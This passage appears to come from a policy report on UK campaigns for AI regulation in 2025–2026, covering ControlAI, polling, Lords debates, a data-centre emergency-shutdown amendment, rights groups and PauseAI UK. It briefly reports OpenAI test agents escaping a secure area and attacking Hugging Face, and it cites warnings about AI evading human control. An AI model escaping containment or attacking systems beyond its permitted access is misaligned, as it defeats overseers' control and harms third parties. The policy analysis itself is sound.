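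The contrast between specialised AI and superintelligence leaves out most of the AI that people use. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party), later drew the distinction more carefully in the Lords. He said that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already outperforms every human, but only at that one task, and that general-purpose AI was still on the lowest of five levels in a Google DeepMind classification. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which the government wanted its departments to use, are neither specialised nor superintelligent. The signatories do not say whether these general-purpose systems are good or dangerous.

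The last sentence would still affect them. In it, the signatories say Britain can have the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The wording is very close to Labour's manifesto, so a government backbencher could sign out of loyalty to it, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass ministers.

None of the four sentences mentions a ban. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, who signed, told the Lords that ControlAI's full proposals would prohibit deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibit certain dangerous capabilities, and require proof of safety before release and licences for developers of advanced AI. ControlAI had also written a "surgical" bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to 10 Downing Street. Signatories endorsed none of these details, so the list of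 their names is weak evidence of support for a ban.

ControlAI was using the language of security before Peter Kyle renamed AISI on 14 February 2025. Sixteen parliamentarians had signed by the time it released a poll on 6 February, according to BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*. By contrast, the group fitted its case on growth to a plan that ministers had already published.

### The February 2025 poll

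YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, three days after the Action Plan came out, and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists these levels of support.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| Laws that hold companies accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
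| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| A ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Making AISI a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Licences for developers | 71% |
| A ban on AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| A ban on AI that could become smarter than people | 60% |

*The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), a TIME exclusive, reported the results and stressed the gap between voters and ministers. The poll supports that reading. It also helps to explain the campaign statement, because general demands for safety and testing were more popular than ControlAI's main goal, a ban on smarter-than-human AI. A clear majority of 60% supported the ban, but support for a "safety regime", a phrase few people would object to, was 27 points higher.

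The percentages need some caution, because ControlAI's summary does not include the questions. It describes one as a choice between "the current unregulated approach" and government supervision "designed to prevent potential dangers". Most people given those two descriptions will choose supervision. The published results do not show how respondents would have weighed safety against jobs or investment, as ministers were doing that month.

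### How ControlAI collected names

ControlAI's staff began writing to parliamentarians in late 2024, with no existing contacts. They offered each one a briefing on the risk of extinction, and at the end asked for a signature that ControlAI could publish with the parliamentarian's name and photograph. They then encouraged supporters to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. About three of ControlAI's nine to 15 staff did this work full time.

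The number of signatories grew from 16 in February 2025 to more than 100 that December and 125 by 5 May 2026. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. They included Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), AI minister under Rishi Sunak, and Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary.

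The fullest account of the method is an analysis that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Staff held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after one. If that rate held for all 160, the meetings produced about 78 signatures, and the rest came from politicians who signed by email or had already decided to sign. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures.

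The two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a network that some ControlAI staff helped to found and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed all this and asked readers for criticism, but concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk.

They compared the campaign with eight others and judged its speed to be "at or near the top". Two of the eight did not recruit parliamentarians, since one signed up local councillors and the other collected pledges from voters. The result for the other six depends on who is counted. The table uses the figures from that comparison but includes only MPs, because a government needs their votes to pass a law.

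| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Time | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding law on the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on membership of the EU | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A law to cut carbon emissions | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

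By this measure ControlAI recruited at the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The writers reasonably answer that the other campaigns started with advantages. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. MPs could support the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, a formal but easy way to register an opinion. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Recruiting some 46 MPs to such an unfamiliar cause with three staff was an achievement, but the comparison does not show that it was exceptional.

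The bigger difficulty with counting signatures is that backbenchers can ask for a bill but do not decide what the government legislates on. The same analysis also covered ministers' published diaries for the last quarter of 2024 and the whole of 2025, and found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, against 28 for everyone outside the industry. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and the diaries omit many informal contacts. But the companies had far more recorded meetings than ControlAI with the people who could introduce a bill.

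### Two debates in the Lords, January 2026

In January 2026, two peers who supported ControlAI questioned the government in House of Lords debates that end without a vote. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. His question quoted a recent warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech and asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and promote an international agreement to prohibit it.

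Nine of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister that day are on ControlAI's list of supporters, but their speeches differed. Berry did not ask for a ban, and wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better coordination of international standards. Colgrain, who is not on the list, made the economic argument that companies had been left expecting heavy rules without knowing what they would be, and that this would not encourage growth.

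Lord Leong, a government whip, replied for ministers. He took the MI5 warning seriously, accepted that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by 2030, and said the government was "not complacent". He then described its existing work through AISI, such as testing models and funding alignment research. He said most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by the bodies that already supervised medicine, finance and other sectors.

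Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied by asking whether the government should regulate infrastructure, data or models, and added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to have one AI bill "to cover everything". Labour had promised only a law for developers of the most powerful models, so his own government had already answered the question of what to regulate.

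Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January, three days after he had raised the subject at question time (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He too thanked ControlAI. He asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence, but began by congratulating the government on a scheme to bring AI experts into Whitehall with money from Meta, and said he was "no Luddite". He argued that countries could agree on a moratorium because they had agreed to ban chemical weapons and cut nuclear arsenals in difficult times.

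Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five supported a moratorium and five thought it unworkable or undesirable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. He preferred a consultation on whether to give AISI a statutory footing and compel companies to submit their models for testing, which was close to Labour's original plan. Pauline Neville-Jones, a Conservative, liked the idea of a moratorium but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president.

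The Conservative Lord Markham raised the hardest problem for the security argument, which was that a rival could build superintelligence in secret. North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible facilities, and he thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide. He also thought whoever built it first would probably win everything, so a moratorium that bound only the West would worry him more than Western companies' research did. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham was partly attacking a proposal nobody had made, but his doubt about detection applied to an international agreement too.

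Lord Goldsmith had offered a partial answer three weeks earlier. The most advanced systems depend on chips that only a few machines can make, and companies install those chips in enormous data centres, some in Britain. Governments could watch these points in the supply chain. Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do.

Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister in the business and technology departments, said the government was prepared to take further action on AI but that she could not "speculate on any further legislation". She ended by talking about growth zones, investment in British start-ups and training. She said Britain's security depended on being competitive, and that its ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI was the way to "keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026) reported this argument as Lloyd's grounds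 for dismissing Hunt's request in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*.

ControlAI had told parliamentarians that Britain should restrict superintelligence because it endangered national security. Lloyd and Markham showed how easily this argument could be reversed. A minister could accept that AI mattered enormously to security and conclude that falling behind was the greater danger, as Matt Clifford had argued in the Action Plan. To answer this, campaigners had to show that a race would make every country less safe, including the winner. Hunt tried to do so by pointing out that no government, including Trump's, wanted to lose control of its military systems.

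When the Lords returned to the subject on 3 February, Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary", carefully and "without stifling innovation", but he gave no date (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

### The data centre amendment, March to June 2026

ControlAI's next attempt was narrower. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had already introduced to update Britain's rules on protecting essential services from cyber-attack. ControlAI helped him draft the clause, which concerned emergency powers to shut down data centres and which newspapers called the "kill switch". Its 11 co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent. Sobel later introduced a bill on superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted (Pinsent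 Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes it).

The text is in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would not have shut anything down by itself. It would have allowed regulations giving a cabinet minister the power to close a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

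- someone or something had compromised an important network or information system;
- an AI system that a data centre used or deployed had caused this or contributed to it;
- the result was a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would then have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. An operator who failed to do so would commit an offence, but could ask the High Court to cancel the minister's measures or award compensation. Every six months the government would have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including AI that could "escape human oversight".

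ControlAI wrote in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the clause could produce the first legal definition of superintelligence. That is a generous reading, because the drafters used the term only in the section on six-monthly reports. There they gave "superintelligent AI" as one example of systems that can threaten national security, escape oversight and upset international stability, without saying how it differs from the others.

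A more serious gap was that the drafters defined a system as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Read literally, the emergency power would not cover a model still being tested, although the drafters did want to place duties on data centres used for training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If something similar happened in a British data centre, the emergency power might not apply. The power could never reach American data centres, where companies train most frontier models.

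Sobel argued for the clause entirely on security grounds. He told The Telegraph that superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". He also used the government's enthusiasm for data centres to support his case, with an argument that MPs who backed the Action Plan's growth zones could accept. When MPs debated the bill's final changes on 16 June, he said that having data centres in Britain allowed the government to regulate them, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

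MPs voted on only three amendments that day. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists two, on digital sovereignty and a register of hostile foreign powers. The third appears, from Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026), to have concerned sharing data with countries that do not hold fair trials. The government defeated every amendment for which voting figures are available. NC12 was not among the three, so it almost certainly lapsed without a decision. A more modest proposal to send AISI, within 72 hours, technical information about cyber incidents involving machine learning did not reach a vote either.

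NC12 is a useful test of whether MPs who signed ControlAI's statement would support a concrete proposal. Nine of its 12 sponsors are on ControlAI's list, and they make up about a fifth of the MPs who had signed. The other signatories may well have approved of it, since many MPs never sponsor amendments to bills outside their field. The other three sponsors, George Freeman, Samantha Niblett and Iqbal Mohamed, are not on the list. A proposal about infrastructure may have attracted some MPs who would not sign a statement about extinction.

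### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also wanted a law on frontier AI and made its case in terms that ministers used, but it addressed officials rather than parliamentarians. Colgrain's complaint about uncertainty for businesses was almost the same as the Centre's 2024 warning, though there is no sign that he took it from the Centre.

This approach has advantages when the obstacle is a ministerial decision. Officials draft bills, and they need advice about definitions, thresholds and enforcement more than another signature. Specialists can solve problems like ControlAI's difficulty with the meaning of "used or deployed" before a bill reaches Parliament. The Centre also did not have to persuade ministers that extinction was a realistic possibility, because it could recommend testing or clearer rules to someone who worried only about cyber-attacks.

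Its influence is much harder to judge, because advice to officials leaves few public traces. The Centre has no equivalent of ControlAI's list of 125 names, and the bill it wanted was delayed, as were the bills other groups wanted. Ministers may have overruled officials who agreed with its advice, but no published evidence confirms this. ControlAI's public campaign could at least make the delay awkward for the government. By the end of 2025, its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, was calling the government "timid" and asking Starmer to show independence from Washington. An organisation that depends on officials' trust would find it difficult to make criticisms like these.

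### What the security argument gained and left out

By arguing from national security, ControlAI won supporters whom a campaign about ethics or corporate power would probably not have reached. Browne compared superintelligence to the invention of nuclear weapons, and peers who spoke for the campaign could cite MI5 and AISI, which ministers could hardly dismiss. Leong and Lloyd both accepted that loss of control was a legitimate concern for government, but neither offered a consultation, a bill or a date. Starmer's government ended in July 2026 without introducing the law.

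The argument also drew some supporters towards the government's industrial policy. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who by that month was leading ControlAI's parliamentary campaign, said success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in British AI, because the country relied completely on American and Chinese models. These aims are compatible if Britain invests in specialised systems, but they may conflict if it tries to build frontier models, since ControlAI wants to restrain the companies that do so.

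Several peers tried to widen the discussion. Baroness Kidron, who had signed ControlAI's statement, said that AI would escape control because people had designed systems for which nobody was responsible. She was as worried about public services' dependence on American suppliers as about runaway AI, and mentioned a £240 million Ministry of Defence contract with the software company Palantir. Clement-Jones said that renaming AISI had muddled safety and security, and asked for a definition of safety that included financial, social and mental harm. Signing the statement had not committed anyone to these points, and a minister could have satisfied it completely without addressing them.

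The second sentence of the statement posed a particular problem for rights and accountability groups because it praised specialised AI in public services without conditions. That category includes police facial recognition and programs that rank benefit claimants by their risk of fraud. Such systems harm the people they wrongly accuse, and ControlAI's signatories had agreed to welcome AI of this kind.

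## Rights groups and protesters against the growth agenda, 2025 to July 2026

Of the rights and accountability groups, Open Rights Group came closest to rejecting the government's aims outright. It wanted Parliament to ban several of the systems that ControlAI's signatories had agreed to welcome. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that ministers would not get the growth they wanted without regulating AI. PauseAI UK, which mainly feared human extinction, spent much of 2025 campaigning against a company.

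### Open Rights Group's case for bans

In Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), a petition to Keir Starmer's successor, the campaigners wrote that Starmer had "succumbed to pressure from Big Tech" and pursued growth "over our rights". They wanted Parliament to ban:

- systems that claim to predict crime or a person's risk of committing it, and facial recognition that collects biometric data on a mass scale;
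- AI decisions about people in vulnerable situations, including decisions on asylum, immigration, welfare, policing and access to essential public services;
- systems that infer sensitive characteristics from biometric data, score people socially or scan children's faces online.

For most other uses, they wanted rules that would require the state to disclose how it uses AI, let people challenge automated decisions, and make large platforms explain why they promote or suppress content and give users more control over what they see.

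The ban on decisions about vulnerable people would go furthest, because ministers wanted AI throughout public services, but it is not clear how much it would cover. In June 2026 Open Rights Group published a report on two AI tools used in the Home Office's asylum casework, and said it thought the tools could be unlawful. If a tool only prepares material for an official, ministers could argue that a person still makes the decision, and the campaigners did not explain in the petition whether the ban would apply.

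The Action Plan itself is good evidence that ministers put growth first. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later reached a milder version of the same conclusion. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it wrote that the government had focused on "the growth benefits", though it had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The evidence that companies made ministers put growth first is weaker. Ministers met the industry far more often than they met campaigners, but Labour had already tied AI to growth in its manifesto.

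The campaigners also overstated the promise that Starmer had broken. They wrote that Labour had promised to regulate AI, but its planned law applied to a few developers and would not have covered asylum tools or police cameras. Labour had never offered the wider regulation that Open Rights Group wanted.

Ministers do not seem to have answered the group directly. Lord Leong gave their general reply in the Lords in January 2026, saying that existing regulators should deal with AI at the point of use.

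In autumn 2026 the petition had 114 signatures, short of its target of 500. Far more people tell pollsters they want AI regulated.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the public

The Ada Lovelace Institute published two national surveys in 2025. It ran the first with the Alan Turing Institute and reported it that March in *How do people feel about AI?* The researchers questioned 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024, before the Action Plan came out. They drew the sample from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruits at random, and 62% of the people they invited took part. They included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian people, because most surveys of attitudes to AI include too few of them.

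The second survey, of 1,928 adults in late 2025, covered only regulation. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, presented the results in an opinion article that December (Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*).

| Survey | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | What, if anything, would make you more comfortable with AI? (Several answers allowed) | 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% a way to appeal against AI decisions |
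| First | How important is it that government or regulators, and not just companies, can stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product? | 88% thought it important |
| Second | Companies should not roll out AI until it is proved safe, "even if this slows things down" | 89% agreed |
| Second | Certain uses need limits or bans for ethical or social reasons, "even if they bring economic benefit" | Almost three-quarters agreed |
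| Second | It is important to keep up with other countries, "even if this means lighter rules" | 38% agreed |
| Second | How important is it that AI is regulated independently? | 89% thought it important |

The 72% who chose laws were ticking things that would make them more comfortable, and could tick as many as they liked. The survey did not ask which law they wanted or what they would give up for it, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The rise from 62% in the previous survey, in 2022/23, is better evidence, because the institute asked the same question both times. The National Centre for Social Research also found that support for laws was common on both the left and the right.

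The institute improved the second survey by including costs. But people tend to agree with statements read to them, and few would defend selling a product that nobody had shown to be safe. The public split when pollsters offered two attractive options. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports that 43% wanted to move responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% wanted to move fast and stay at the frontier. In the same poll, 56% thought policymakers should be cautious about new laws, in case of unintended consequences. ITIF favours light regulation, the Ada Lovelace Institute favours more, and each got answers closer to its own view. Opinion may have shifted in the 17 months between the polls, but hardly by enough to explain the difference between 43% and 89%.

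The institute's findings on particular systems partly supported Open Rights Group. Concern about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits rose from 44% to 59% in two years. Police facial recognition worried 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. Yet of the six uses the institute asked about both times, police facial recognition was one of only three for which people still saw more benefit than cause for concern, so majority support for regulating AI did not mean majority support for banning the cameras.

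### Trust as a condition of adoption

The institute used these figures to make an economic argument. In the press release for the first survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), Octavia Field Reid warned that the gap between policy and public expectations could cause a backlash, particularly among minoritised groups, and hold back adoption. She said nothing would be a greater barrier to AI's potential than a lack of public trust. Gaia Marcus had made much the same point about the Action Plan in January, before she had the new data.

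Parker developed the argument in December. Just over half the public did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the industry's needs ahead of theirs when it regulated AI. She argued that promises from companies or ministers to behave well could therefore not create confidence, and that people would need an independent regulator that could order tests and withdraw products. She also challenged Starmer's promise to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Organisations that buy AI cannot examine the models inside it, and she argued that without regulation they would never be able to.

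Her best evidence came from institutions. She cited a study in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI, and said that many police forces had held back from newer biometric systems because the law was unclear. Major insurers were trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

The trust argument works less well for individuals. The institute itself found that 40% of the public had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT by November 2024, although Britain had no general AI law and people had grown more worried about all six uses it had asked about before. People evidently adopt technology that makes them uneasy. They also cannot lose trust in a system they have never heard of, and only 18% knew that AI might assess benefit claims. The argument therefore gives ministers little reason to protect those claimants, whom the rights groups worried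 about most.

In making this case, the Ada Lovelace Institute was mostly adapting. It accepted that Britain should adopt AI widely and argued that regulation would help. Supporters of the growth agenda reasoned in the same way. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* treats trust as a means of speeding up adoption, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, which announced that paper, refers to building "the trust needed for the government's growth agenda". Ministers also wrote in January 2026 that safe and trusted AI was "a precondition for growth". To build that trust, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an independent regulator with legal powers, while ministers relied on AISI, commercial checks of AI products and supervised trials.

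The institute did go beyond the government's focus on economic growth by asking whether society should forbid some economically beneficial uses of AI, so it probably wanted to do more than help adoption. It also told ministers that economic arguments alone could not justify releasing a product.

The day before the December results came out, Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, told a Commons committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill", as Hersey (2025) pointed out in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. She said the government would look for specific areas that needed rules. This in effect answered the institute's call for independent oversight of AI in general, but it did not explain the delay to the law on frontier AI, which was never meant to be all-encompassing.

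### "One Year On" and the AI Growth Lab

On 29 January 2026 ministers published *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, in which they said they had met 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations. They listed £28.2 billion of investment in five AI Growth Zones, a million free training courses, and AI assistance for a third of the chest X-rays in the National Health Service.

Ministers gave safety and regulation less than two pages. AISI would receive £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review. The Ada Lovelace Institute had stressed all year that regulators needed money. Ministers named two funds for them, worth £12.5 million in total. Regulators would publish plans for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation" and report on them annually, as Clifford had wanted. Ministers did not mention discrimination, human rights, or the frontier AI consultation they had scheduled for "Spring 2025".

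Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, gave the government "a solid C", perhaps a B minus. She calculated that it had met only half the recommendations on regulation and blamed a "Washington effect", in which American caution about new laws had discouraged other governments. She also wrote that stronger AI legislation had not been among the original commitments, but ministers had promised to consult on it when they answered recommendation 23, and then quietly dropped that commitment. That spring Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* called for a law covering the whole economy. It described the choice between innovation and regulation as false and repeated Marcus's warning that "wait and see" becomes "whack-a-mole".

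Ministers did plan to legislate, but to relax rules. They proposed the AI Growth Lab on 21 October 2025 and took evidence on it until 7 January 2026. Most British sandboxes only offer advice, but under the plan in the department's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the government could suspend or change particular rules for a limited time while officials supervised a product in a live market. If a trial succeeded, ministers might make the change permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than a bill.

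The Lab revived Clifford's idea of a central body that could issue licences overriding a sector's rules, a part of the Action Plan that ministers had passed over a year earlier. Ministers answered the obvious objection in advance with "red lines", rules that the Lab could never relax. These would include consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Officials could stop a trial at any time, and consumers would keep their existing rights to redress.

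One of the department's examples shows how hard it would be to draw the red lines. Under British rules on medical radiation, a registered professional must take legal responsibility for each scan and for interpreting it, so AI cannot read scans alone. The department suggested that the Lab could test changing this requirement. But the rules exist to protect patients, so they look like the kind of safety provision ministers had promised not to change.

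Campaigners mostly tried to improve the AI Growth Lab. In *DSIT consultation on proposed AI Growth Lab*, the consumer group Which? backed a single scheme for the whole economy but feared that people would struggle to get redress when several regulators shared responsibility. The Institute for the Future of Work explained in *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) that influencing the Lab was especially important because ministers had "postponed indefinitely" a separate AI bill, and that the charity already had its own project to test rules for AI at work. Parker was more hostile, complaining that the government was prioritising exemptions while it had slowed down on safeguards for frontier AI. PauseAI members discussed a proposal to ask for red lines on existential risk, *Respond to the UK government's 'AI growth lab' regulatory sandbox consultation*, but it is unclear whether they sent anything.

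The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed the order of priorities. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers for sandboxes like the Lab, but no AI bill, which Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called "conspicuous in its absence". *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that industry groups welcomed the powers but still complained of uncertainty, while others worried about safeguards. The government replied, in briefing papers quoted by Pinsent Masons, that trials would have "strict safeguards", including protections for human rights.

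Ministers had relaxed very little regulation by the time Starmer left office. On 5 June the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that details of the legislation would follow "shortly" (Parallel Parliament). That month the government opened a first version of the Lab, for legal services, without the power to suspend any rules. Companies would get joint advice from four regulators, and the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* says that legal requirements "will remain the same".

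### PauseAI UK and Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK wanted a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, which British ministers were unlikely to grant. In 2025 it turned to Google with a smaller demand. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test models before deploying them, to use independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how governments were involved, "if at all". On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short one 22 days later. On 28 April it added 17 pages of results and mentioned external testers, but did not name them.

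The complaint is stronger on disclosure than on testing, because Google had not promised to let AISI test every model. It had promised to be open about whether AISI did, and for months it would not tell journalists. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* fairly separates the two, accusing the company of violating the spirit of its promise on testing and explicitly breaking its promise on disclosure.

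On 30 June 2025 the group demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls it the movement's biggest protest yet. PauseAI's event page listed 100 registrations, though attendance may have differed. The organisers asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as "deployed", to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups test each model and when.

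They repeated these demands on 29 August in an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (TIME and Nolan, 2025) reports 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, while the group's own list has 63. The 63 were 14 MPs, 22 members of the Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Des Browne, Beeban Kidron and Desmond Swayne, who also supported ControlAI, and the human rights lawyer Shami Chakrabarti. George Freeman and Iqbal Mohamed also signed the letter. They later sponsored the data centre amendment but did not sign ControlAI's statement. Only three of the 14 MPs were Labour, and eight were Greens or members of Plaid Cymru, so the letter put little pressure on the government's own side.

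Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI. It then supplied part of what the protesters had asked for, naming three outside testers and saying that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

PauseAI UK claims a bigger result, pointing out in its first-year review, *One year of PauseAI UK*, that Google gave AISI pre-release access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The timing fits, but AISI also signed or deepened an agreement with Google DeepMind that year, and the company may have planned the access anyway. PauseAI UK does not claim that Google accepted its definition of deployment or published a timetable.

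Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that he had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though other companies had also released models without prompt safety reports. There were also better reasons to choose Google. It had made written promises with a date and a paragraph number, while ministers had promised a law without setting a date for it. Conservatives and Greens alike could criticise a technology company without taking a position on a pause. Each broken promise also helped the case for legislation. Miller said that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and asked for "real regulation". In its review, the group acknowledged a further motive, which was that the letter helped to establish its voice in British AI policy.

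Ministers had not received the letter and do not appear to have replied to it. They usually answered doubts about voluntary testing by citing AISI's work. That answer was fair here because AISI did get the model, but Miller's point was that AISI got it after the public did.

PauseAI UK then turned back to Parliament. In October 2025 it showed parliamentarians a film about a failed Californian AI law, and in December it helped organise a Westminster Hall debate, in which backbenchers raise a subject and a minister responds. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026 it co-organised a march of about 300 people past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in King's Cross. Its largest protest about a year earlier had attracted fewer than 50.

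The group estimates that protest attendance doubles "approximately every 7 months", and imagines a march of a million people that would force a prime minister to negotiate a pause. A trend based on so few protests is unreliable, and even if it held, attendance would take almost seven years to grow from 300 to a million. The organisers expect a serious AI accident to bring people out sooner.

### Shared demands, separate campaigns

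Rights groups and extreme-risk groups both distrusted voluntary commitments and wanted compulsory testing and a public body that could stop a dangerous product. In the institute's second survey, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, the same share ControlAI had found ten months earlier for compulsory testing by AISI. Some politicians worked with both kinds of group. Siân Berry, a Green MP, signed the letter to Hassabis and later wrote a foreword to the report on public services announced in Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI* (2026).

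The organisations seldom campaigned together, partly because the laws they wanted addressed different problems. Some wanted a ban on superintelligence, which would not stop the use of a biased benefits system, while others wanted a ban on predictive policing, which would not slow the training of frontier models. Parliament could pass both, but ministers had offered only one narrow bill and then delayed it, so each side had reason to press for its own priority. Rights groups addressed their own demands to Burnham in November 2026, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

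PauseAI UK also deliberately kept its distance. It presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI "rather than the current harms of AI", because it says future risks are more severe and a movement about them can grow faster as AI improves. It does use worries about jobs and autonomous weapons to attract people, but as "a good stepping stone" towards concern about extinction. Someone who campaigns for asylum seekers might object to having their cause used this way.

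The King's Cross march was the main exception. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups were present in equal numbers. PauseAI UK called this a success in building a coalition between "historically opposed" interests. It was easier to cooperate on a march than it would have been on a bill, because people could object to the same companies for different reasons without agreeing on a text.

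In spring 2026 PauseAI UK also began campaigning for an AI Liability Bill, which would make developers answerable for harm their systems cause, and started to build a coalition behind it. Liability was a more promising basis for an alliance than a pause in AI development, because it could cover a wrongful arrest as well as a cyber-attack. But the group costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its parent organisation had agreed to fund it only until the end of June. With less than a month left, it had raised about £5,000.

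## July to December 2026: a new prime minister and a change of position

Campaigners had failed to persuade Keir Starmer before Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister in July 2026. Burnham came to office promising domestic reform. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities against a "sharpening geopolitical environment". According to a Financial Times analysis included in The Week's press round-up *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at that point. Four months later he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to keep people in control of it.

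His policy changed less than his language. By the start of December he had created a cabinet committee, found more money and proposed an international agreement, but he had not announced the frontier AI law that Labour promised in 2024.

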